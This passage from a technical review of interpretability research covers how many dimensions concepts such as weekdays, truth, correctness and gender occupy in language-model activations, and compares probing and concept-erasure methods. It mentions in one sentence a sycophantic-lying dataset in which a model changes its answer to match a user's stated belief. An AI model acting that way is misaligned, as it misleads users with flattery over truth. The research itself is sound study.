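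Both sets of interventions make sense if the circle stores the starting month and a separate mechanism does the addition. Moving along the circle then changes the answer because it changes one of the numbers being added. The addition also uses more dimensions, since the model spreads the sum over several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues tried swapping subspaces of rank 1 to 8 for months and weekdays, and the largest rank usually worked best, so the best rank may be above 8. The rank a researcher finds for "the month" therefore depends on which stage of the computation they examine.

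In Anthropic's update, Olah suggested that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some reason to treat the days as one multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues reported something similar in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the weekday activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size outside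 the plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 hours the other.

Nothing else they tried filled the gaps between days. Prompts that expressed uncertainty about which of two days was meant moved activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along it. In web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together, and subtracting that common shift left seven clusters. When they steered around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, which may explain why an earlier study reported smooth transitions.

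On this evidence, the weekday circle consists of seven separate states with no meaningful values in between, though arranging them in a ring still takes two dimensions. Weekdays are discrete, so the finding may not extend to colour or temperature, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

### Searching for subspaces without labels

The grouping step in the 2024 search has also proved unreliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three dictionary vectors each for colours, days and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. Statistics about which vectors are active together sorted them by concept, but cosine similarity did not. That may be one reason Engels and colleagues found few interpretable circles, a result they could not explain.

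Counting the dictionary vectors that reconstruct a concept does not give the dimension of its subspace either. Bhalla and colleagues needed many more vectors than the subspace has dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes the excess to the standard training objective, which favours adding directions inside a subspace even when the existing ones already span it.

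Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without using a dictionary. They assume that a variable has only one value at a time, as when the previous word is "the" and therefore no other word. Inside the right subspace, activations should then lie along a few lines, and each activation should have a close neighbour. A wrong division mixes unrelated variables and spreads the activations out. The method therefore rotates the space to minimise the distance between nearest neighbours within each subspace. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges any two whose mutual information, adjusted for their dimensions, exceeds a threshold, so the subspaces' final dimensions depend on that threshold.

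The subspace dimensions the method assigns also depend on the requirement that the subspaces fill the whole space. In a 12-dimensional toy model with two groups of 20 features, the network stored each group in five dimensions, but the method assigned six to each.

Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 by swapping one subspace at a time and measuring how far the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. On their scale, 0 means an equal spread and values near 1 mean that almost all of the effect comes from one subspace. Their method averaged 0.71, clusters of autoencoder vectors 0.56 and random subspaces 0.21. A larger subspace can have a larger effect because swapping it replaces more of the activation. When Huang and Hahn divided each effect by the subspace's dimension, two of the five comparisons between the clusters and their method reversed. For the position of a sentence's subject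 at layer 8, the clusters scored 0.73 and their method 0.63 on raw effects, but 0.39 and 0.70 after the division. For the subject's name, the scores changed from 0.74 and 0.50 to 0.31 and 0.55.

### Four shapes

Researchers describe at least four different arrangements as multidimensional, and k means something different for each.

| Shape | Example | What k counts |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace whose coordinates carry different values | The three languages in the toy network | Coordinates needed to tell the values apart |
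| Cone whose directions all have the same effect | Refusal in some chat models | Independent directions that produce the effect |
| Bundle of one-dimensional features | Dog breeds with a direction each | Independent directions among the features |
| Curved surface inside a larger linear span | A running count of characters in a line | Dimensions of the flat space that contains the surface |

A cone is the set of all sums of k directions with non-negative weights. Different directions in a refusal cone have the same effect, so a higher k means more ways to produce refusal, not more values of the concept. Engels and colleagues use "cone" for something else, a circle whose radius grows with the feature's strength and on which different directions represent different days of the week.

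The number of quantities that vary along a curved surface is easy to confuse with the rank of the surface's linear span. For a circle these are one and two, and for the curve (t, t², t³) they are one and three. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a model that represents its character count on a curve and uses the count to place line breaks. Ablating such a count could require removing every dimension of the span, although only one number varies. Steering along a straight line would leave the curve, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites evidence that leaving such surfaces can destroy a model's fluency. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also finds substantial curvature in how models represent their predictions, but only in numerical tasks.

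### The case for single directions

Defenders of single directions can reply, with good reason, that many apparent subspaces are bundles of single directions. Any concept with a finite number of separate values fits the weighted sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis if each value has its own direction, weighted 1 when that value is present and 0 otherwise. For example, seven weekday directions spaced evenly in a plane produce the circle exactly. Therefore, neither a plot of a circle nor the finding that one direction fails to separate the days can rule out a bundle.

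Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give this position a mathematical basis in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K features on some input. If the assumptions hold, the network's features are not an arbitrary choice of basis.

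The theory also predicts that larger autoencoders will keep many of the features that smaller ones find. In two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 dictionary vectors had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 vectors. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, while principal components mostly shared none. These results weaken Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that autoencoder features vary between runs because many sets of features can cover a curved surface equally well.

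However, the uniqueness theorem does not apply to the weekday case, because its assumption about which combinations of features occur fails there. The embedding of a passage that mentions both Monday and Tuesday can combine the two features, but the activation at a single weekday token normally represents one day, so most combinations never occur.

Researchers can tell a bundle from a continuous surface by testing what happens between the known values. If colour is continuous, descriptions of teal should produce activations between those for blue and green, and moving an activation there should make the model behave as if it had read about teal. If colour is a bundle, that region would be empty, and moving an activation across it would cause an abrupt switch in behaviour or nonsensical output. Researchers should make the edit early in the network, because an edit near the output can look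 smooth for either shape. They should also compare it with an edit of the same size that moves the activation off the surface. Gupta and colleagues ran tests of this kind, and their results favour a bundle for weekdays.

Other shapes require different interventions. To identify a cone, researchers can steer along each direction separately and check that the effect is the same. To test whether two coordinates belong to separate features, they can swap one and leave the other unchanged, since separate features should change independently. In the weekday plane, giving Tuesday Thursday's first coordinate produces (−0.90, 0.78), which is not the position of any day.

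Even if each weekday is a separate feature, a one-dimensional subspace (k = 1) is not justified for the weekdays as a group, because the average activations for the seven days still differ along two dimensions.

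## Reading a concept out: truth and correctness

A linear probe for a two-valued concept such as truth reads a single direction, however many dimensions it is given. The number of dimensions determines how large a subspace training can search for that direction. If the probe fails on new data, the subspace may have been too small, training may have picked the wrong direction within it, or there may have been too few labels to pick well. Researchers studying truth in language models have run into each of these problems.

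### A single truth direction

Marks and Tegmark made the best-known case for a single truth direction by training probes on one kind of statement and testing them on others. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Marks and Tegmark also took the difference between the 13-billion-parameter model's mean activations on true and false statements about cities, and added it to the model's activations on false translations. This moved the model's output 77 percent of the way to its output for true translations. But a direction computed from probable and improbable text containing no facts moved the output 70 percent of the way. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in the translation statements, so this test could not separate them well.

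A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth probes could fail on negated statements. Their probes for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmed facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent.

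These probes were small neural networks with 256 units in their first layer, so they could have used many directions at once. Being limited to a single direction therefore probably doesn't explain this failure.

### Four points in a plane

A hypothetical network with two numbers per activation shows what goes wrong. The first number is the truth value, 1 for true and −1 for false. The second is 2 if the city and the country in the sentence belong together and −2 if they don't. (Marks and Tegmark suggested "close association" as a feature that a probe might mistake for truth.)

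| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference of means for the two affirmed statements is (2, 4), so a probe trained on them projects onto the direction (1, 2). It classifies both affirmed statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. The direction (1, 0) classifies all four correctly, but the affirmed statements provide no basis for choosing it because they lie on one line. Training a neural network on the same statements would leave the same ambiguity.

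With equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements, the difference of means is (2, 0) and the problem disappears. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that training on statements together with their negations improved generalisation. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements, but these made up only about 3 percent of their training data, which may be why they helped so little.

The example also shows that the rank of truth depends on the data. Ablating (1, 0) leaves only the second number, which is 2 for one true and one false statement and −2 for the other two. A linear probe trained on all four statements can now do no better than chance, so truth has a guarding rank of one. But a probe trained only on affirmed statements, or only on negated ones, would still separate true from false perfectly, so hiding truth within each group takes two dimensions.

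Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), reported this kind of plane in real models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction in the plane separates true from false statements in general. Another also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement is negated. A classifier based on the general direction detected simple lies with 95 percent accuracy and more complex ones with 82 percent. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the general direction might itself be a combination of other features, and the reply was that the experiments could not rule this out.

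### The plane changes from layer to layer

Replacing the 2 in the example with a variable strength a gives activations of (1, a) for true affirmed statements and (1, −a) for true negated ones. The cosine between the two truth directions is then

$$\frac{1 - a^2}{1 + a^2}.$$

If a is large, the directions are nearly opposite, and a probe trained on affirmed statements reverses the labels on negated ones. At a = 1, the directions are perpendicular, and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If a is small, the directions almost coincide, and the probe works on both kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark saw these cases in the same order in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

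Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the change across layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent. In the middle layers, the general direction explained the larger share. As the toy model predicts, probes trained on affirmed statements had an AUROC near zero on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, and generalised well by the middle layers.

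The two-dimensional account correctly explains why the early probes failed, but it describes only one stage of processing. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 could conclude that the model has no general notion of truth, while one who looked only at layer 20 might miss the second dimension. Model capability also seems to matter, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

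### Does the general direction generalise?

Negation was one of the easier tests. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on five cities scored 0.82. The researchers also found that when they asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the best probe directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

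*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested truthfulness probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to the others. They failed on sycophantic lying (AUROC about 0.55), where the model changes its answer to match the user's stated belief, and on a dataset whose prompt asks for dishonest statements, so that a true statement violates the instruction. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so one direction was enough to read truthfulness in all of them, although training on one domain didn't find it.

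That direction is not unique. Ying and colleagues used iterative erasure to find five perpendicular directions, each accurate across the domains. The sheared example showed that such a count can exceed the guarding rank, so finding five directions does not establish that truth has five dimensions. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) extends the refusal cone to truth, so its k is the number of directions that all strengthen the same behaviour.

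### A sweep from 1 to 32 dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho and colleagues varied the rank of the subspace while keeping everything else fixed, which none of these earlier experiments did. They studied the correctness of answers, using 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, they gave the model a correct and an incorrect answer and recorded the activation at the last token.

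The researchers chose the subspaces with partial least squares, which finds the direction along which the data has the greatest covariance with the label. For a two-valued label, this direction is the difference between the two class means after each coordinate has been rescaled. The method then removes what that direction explains and finds the next one. In each subspace of 1 to 32 dimensions, they trained a logistic regression probe and tested it on unseen questions. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models.

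| Model | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.672 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.842 | 0.810 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.876 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.939 |

Every model's performance peaked between 2 and 8 dimensions and was lower at 32. Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal has 2 to 8 dimensions.

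The exact dimension at which each score peaks means little. Qwen2.5-14B has the same score at 2, 3 and 4 dimensions to three decimal places. GPT-2's scores at those dimensions differ by at most 0.008, while the standard deviation between test folds is 0.016 to 0.019. Changing the protocol affects scores more. GPT-2 with k = 8 on TruthfulQA scored 0.720 in this sweep, but 0.757 and 0.767 in the paper's other experiments. In a separate sweep of Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA peaked at 12 dimensions, which the main sweep didn't test, though the score at 8 was almost as high. The other datasets in that sweep peaked at 2, 3 and 5. On one of them, science questions from SciQ, a single dimension scored 0.963 and the best subspace 0.967.

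The gain from one dimension to two is better supported, since it appears in all 11 models and ranges from 0.024 to 0.054. But it doesn't show that correctness occupies two dimensions. In the earlier example of the sheared activation (S + N, N), the label is the sign of S. Partial least squares first finds the direction (1, 0), which reads S + N and gets the label right 75 percent of the time. With a second dimension, the probe can subtract N and get every label right. The sweep would therefore peak at k = 2, even though one direction is sufficient, because the second dimension is used only to cancel N. A similar effect could explain the gain in real models.

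### Why GPT-2 gets worse

The most striking result in the sweep is that GPT-2's score falls from 0.76 at 3 dimensions to 0.62 at 32. Cho and colleagues argue that this is informative about the concept, because adding dimensions would not lower the score if correctness were spread across many directions. They also say that, with a fixed number of labels, the extra dimensions lead the probe to fit noise. Overfitting is enough to explain the fall, and it undermines their first argument, because a probe can overfit in 32 dimensions whether the signal occupies 3 of them or all 32.

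Within a training fold, the 32-dimensional subspace contains the 3-dimensional one, so it can't hold less information about correctness. A probe on all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions scored 0.80 in one experiment and 0.75 in another, which confirms that the signal is still present at high rank. But the estimate of the best direction gets worse at higher rank, and the fold-to-fold standard deviation grows from 0.003 at one dimension to 0.034 at 32. Partial least squares probably makes this worse than an ordinary high-dimensional probe would, because it also uses the training labels to choose the subspace. Its later directions can fit chance patterns in those labels, and the probe then trains on the same labels again.

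Repeating the sweep with different numbers of labels would help settle the question. If the peak moved to higher k as labels were added, its position would reflect the size of the dataset at least as much as the model. Cho and colleagues varied the number of labels, but at a fixed rank. For Qwen2-7B at k = 8, the score of a classifier that compares distances to the two class averages rose from 0.64 with 10 labels to 0.91 with 400. This change is far larger than any between neighbouring ranks in the sweep.

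### When a probe fails on another dataset

Cho and colleagues also trained probes on TruthfulQA in a 5-dimensional subspace and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Yet 8-dimensional probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored up to 0.96 on SciQ, 0.89 on CommonsenseQA and 0.95 on FEVER.

The negation failure occurred because truth-related differences filled a plane and the training data covered only one line of it. Here the rank is adequate on each dataset, but the subspace found on TruthfulQA has the wrong orientation for the others. Rank still has some effect. For Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.50 on SciQ when it used all 3,584 dimensions and 0.64 when it used 5. Both scores are far below the 0.95 of a probe trained on SciQ.

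Other researchers have described the problem as orthogonality. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared correctness directions from three benchmarks. The cosines were below 0.15 in absolute value in two small models, but the directions were partly aligned in a third. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets and found that most pairs had cosines below 0.5. This is a looser standard because it includes any angle above 60 degrees.

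A low cosine can be misleading, though, because it counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the second coordinate varies independently of the first and only a hundredth as much. Their cosine is 0.10, but their scores on the data are almost identical. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, here the covariance of the test activations:

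$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is 0.995 in the example. In their experiments it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, since a probe whose scores track those of a good probe will usually be good too. Computing the correlation also requires a probe trained on the target dataset, so it is more useful for explaining a failed transfer than for predicting one.

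Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and Cho and colleagues report an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the two directions. Unrelated directions would give scores near chance, but the probe that scored 0.18 usually ranks wrong answers above right ones, as the early truth probes did with negated statements. Some property that accompanies correct answers in TruthfulQA may accompany incorrect ones in HaluEval.

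Training on several datasets can correct the orientation. Liu, Chen and colleagues had already used more than 40 datasets for this purpose in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one, average transfer rose from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B. The three GPT-2 models barely improved, reaching 0.50 to 0.56. They were the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be responsible.

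By contrast, Azizian and colleagues' probes still performed much worse on a seventh dataset after training on the other six. They then used labels from the seventh dataset to search for the best weighted sum of the six existing probe vectors, but the result also performed worse than a probe trained directly on that dataset. Their labels recorded whether the model's own generated answer was correct, whereas Cho and colleagues supplied the answers, so the two studies may have measured different signals. If the target direction lies outside the span of the six probe vectors, a low rank measured on one dataset does not limit how many dimensions correctness occupies across many datasets.

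## Erasing a concept: gender and grammatical information

A probe needs only one good direction to read a concept. Erasing the concept is harder, because it means removing every direction that a new probe could use. For gender in word embeddings, researchers first estimated that they had to remove one direction, then dozens or hundreds, then one again. The estimate changed partly because they found better directions and partly because they changed how they tested whether gender had been erased.

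### One direction in word embeddings

A word embedding gives every word a fixed vector, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove stereotypes from words such as "nurse" while leaving "mother" and "father" gendered. They found a gender subspace of dimension k = 1, subtracted each neutral word's projection onto it, and rescaled the remainder to length one. They then adjusted gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replacing the parts outside the subspace with their average and placing the two words symmetrically inside it, so that a neutral word such as "babysit" was equally far from both.

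They measured a word's bias by its projection onto the gender direction. Ablating that direction makes the measure zero by construction, so it cannot detect gender information stored elsewhere.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be recovered from debiased vectors. They took the 1,000 words that were most biased before debiasing and used a clustering algorithm to split their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender labels 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

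k = 1 may have been too low, but the direction could also have been wrong. Gonen and Goldberg labelled words by their original projection onto the difference between "he" and "she". Suppose this projection is the first of two jointly normal coordinates, each with variance one, and the second has a correlation of 0.6 with it. Ablating the first coordinate leaves the second, which still predicts the label about 70 percent of the time. Ablating both would remove the label, but so would ablating the single direction (1, 0.6). What remains is proportional to the second coordinate minus 0.6 times the first. This is uncorrelated with the first coordinate, so a classifier can't use it to predict the label.

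### Removing directions until linear probes fail

Ravfogel and colleagues thought one direction was too few. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is the loop used for the iterative erasure count. It trains a linear classifier, ablates the classifier's direction, and repeats until a new classifier can no longer do better than always guessing the majority class. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the combined edit projects onto the classifiers' shared nullspace, the directions that all of them ignore.

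Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe word embeddings, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the male-biased and female-biased words perfectly before the edit, but its accuracy was 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. To check whether INLP did better only because it removed more directions, they compared ten rounds of it with removing the ten pair differences that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. Accuracy fell to 54.4 percent with INLP, but only to 80.7 percent with the hand-picked directions. They concluded that the embeddings encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think to list.

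The experiment on BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, ran for 300 rounds on short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

Some of those rounds were meant to hide gender within each profession, which is stricter than hiding it overall. Men and women can have the same mean activation across all biographies while differing among nurses and, in the opposite way, among surgeons. A classifier trained only on nurses could then still recover gender. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. Making the means equal within every profession could require removing up to 28 directions, one for each profession's difference of means, even though removing one is enough to make them equal across the biographies as a whole.

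### Back to one direction

INLP removes the direction that reads gender best, which is generally not the direction whose removal does most harm to the next probe. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for the second kind directly. They set up a game in which a probe with weights θ tries to predict the label y and an eraser chooses a projection P that removes k directions:

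$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell\,(y_n,\ \theta^\top P h_n),$$

where ℓ is the probe's loss. For least-squares regression the solution is exact. The eraser should remove the covariance between the activations and the label, whereas INLP removes the regression weights, the same mismatch that produced an extra round in the sheared example.

For classifiers they used an approximate method, R-LACE. Projections of a fixed rank form an awkward set to search, so R-LACE allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. It then repeats three steps:

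1. Hold P fixed and adjust the probe to lower its loss.
2. Hold the probe fixed and adjust P to raise that loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the permitted set.

On GloVe, removing one direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 percent to almost 50 percent, while INLP had not reached chance after removing 20. Removing the first k principal components of the ten pair differences had no significant effect for any k from 1 to 10. At k = 10, these components span the same subspace as the ten hand-picked directions, whose removal lowered accuracy to 80.7 percent in the INLP experiment. The two papers' results therefore differ on how much removing those directions lowers accuracy, though in both it stayed far above chance.

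The results for BERT show more clearly what the choice of direction is worth. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5 percent.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8 | 77.3 |

R-LACE at k = 1 shows that a single direction does matter for gender, and that removing gender need not lower profession accuracy by seven points. Someone who tested only INLP would conclude that one direction hardly matters if they used k = 1, or that removing gender requires that loss of accuracy if they used k = 100.

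Mean projection needs no search. It ablates the difference between the class means, which gives both classes the same mean. With three classes, it ablates two directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* compared it with INLP on male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. Linear accuracy fell to 34.1 percent with mean projection and 34.9 percent with INLP, both close to chance (one in three). INLP generally needed 10 to 15 projections. The paper attributes this to INLP's use of support vector machines, whose direction depends on the words near the boundary between the classes. Most words in each class lie farther from the boundary and can stay separated after the ablation.

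### Why one direction is enough

A linear probe gives an activation h the score b + w · h, so if two classes have the same mean activation μ, they also have the same average score, b + w · μ. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality), so the probe does no better than one that gives every input that score. *LEACE* proves this and also the converse, that if the means differ, some linear probe can improve on a constant guess. Two means differ along one direction, so erasing a two-valued concept never requires removing more than one direction, and erasing a concept with c values never requires removing more than c − 1.

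The *LEACE* method uses this freedom to change the activations as little as possible. It rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, ablates the difference of means there, and undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued concept the whole edit is

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where δ is the difference of means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance of the activations. In other words, it reads the concept with the best least-squares weights and subtracts the reading along δ. In the sheared example (S + N, N), mean projection produces (0, N) and *LEACE* produces (N, N). Both edits have rank one and hide S completely, but the first moves an activation by a mean squared distance of 2 and the second by 1.

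On the BERT biographies, *LEACE* reduced gender prediction to chance and lowered profession accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. It also narrowed the gap in how often the profession classifier recognised men and women in the same job, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap widened to 0.158, even though linear probes still could not predict gender across the dataset as a whole. This is probably because the means for men and women can match overall but differ within a job, the same problem that led to INLP's profession-by-profession rounds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore treats hiding an attribute within each task group as a separate constraint.

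### What a rank-one erasure leaves behind

Distributions with equal means can still differ, and a nonlinear probe can use those differences, as in the |S| > 1 example. After R-LACE removed one direction from GloVe, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still predicted gender with more than 90 percent accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still reached 85 percent accuracy.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended the minimax game to nonlinear probes through kernels, which in effect let a linear probe use many nonlinear functions of the activation. But *LEACE* notes that an eraser fitted with one kernel generalises poorly to others.

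The best variant in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) removes the difference in means between the two genders with a version of *LEACE*, then learns a further projection that makes the remaining distributions as similar as possible. On GloVe, a nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 51.8 percent when the method kept 125 of the 300 dimensions. On BERT, it fell from 99.4 to 55.9 percent when the method kept 150 of 768, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent. Erasing the same concept from the same kind of activation therefore requires removing one direction against linear probes and about 600 against a small neural network. The larger figure comes from one optimiser and is not a proven minimum. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single rank is best, because each trades erasure against the usefulness of what is left.

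Even complete erasure at rank one would not show that a network handles the concept with a one-dimensional mechanism. Suppose a network stores grammatical number twice, as h = (y + e₁, y + e₂), where y is +1 for plural and −1 for singular and the e's are independent noise. It uses the first coordinate to choose verbs and the second to choose pronouns. The difference of means points along (1, 1). Ablating that direction subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each, which leaves

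$$\left(\tfrac{e_1-e_2}{2},\ \tfrac{e_2-e_1}{2}\right).$$

y has been completely removed, so even a nonlinear probe cannot recover it. But the network had two copies of y and used each for a different purpose, so changing only the first coordinate would have changed the verbs and not the pronouns.

The proof about class means applies to every two-valued label, including one assigned by coin flips. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also tests R-LACE on raw photographs of faces with 2,500 pixels each. Removing one direction brought the accuracy of linear classifiers for smiles, glasses, beards and hats to within one percentage point of always guessing the majority class. For glasses, the edit added something like sunglasses to every face. Pixels do not store glasses in a one-dimensional variable, but removing one direction still works because two averages always differ along a single line,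 so rank-one erasability is not evidence of how a network represents a concept.

### Amnesic probing

The number of directions matters most when researchers use erasure to find out what a model relies on. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed erasing a property from the activations, running the rest of the model, and checking whether its predictions get worse. The paper used this test to argue that a probe's success in reading a property does not mean that the model uses it. If the edit also removes much else, however, worse predictions do not show that the model uses the property, and the original experiments used INLP for the edit.

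*LEACE* repeated the test on BERT for parts of speech, with 18 tags such as noun and verb. A linear classifier for 18 classes has 18 weight vectors, so each round of INLP removed 18 dimensions. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a new probe still did better than chance. The LEACE method needed to remove only 17 dimensions to bring a new probe down to chance.

INLP did the most damage at layer 6 when it erased part of speech from BERT, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that BERT's use of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. It discounts the INLP result because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, and the effect of that is hard to attribute to one concept. This criticism of INLP is right, but the layers after an edit could also rebuild the tags from nonlinear traces. BERT has half its layers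 left after an edit at layer 6 and almost none after one at layer 11, so the late peak may partly reflect how few layers remained to recover the information.

To keep later layers from recovering the erased information, the same researchers erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models. They fitted an edit for the first layer, ran the edited activations through that layer, fitted the next edit to the result, and so on. Doing this with INLP would have turned the output into gibberish. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an older method that removes as many directions as *LEACE*, and the last row is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

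| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| *LEACE* | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The qualitative conclusion of amnesic probing still holds here, since removing part-of-speech information hurts every model even with LEACE, the gentler method. But the size of the effect depends on the method. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rises by 2.55 bits with SAL and 1.04 bits with LEACE.

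### What random controls can rule out

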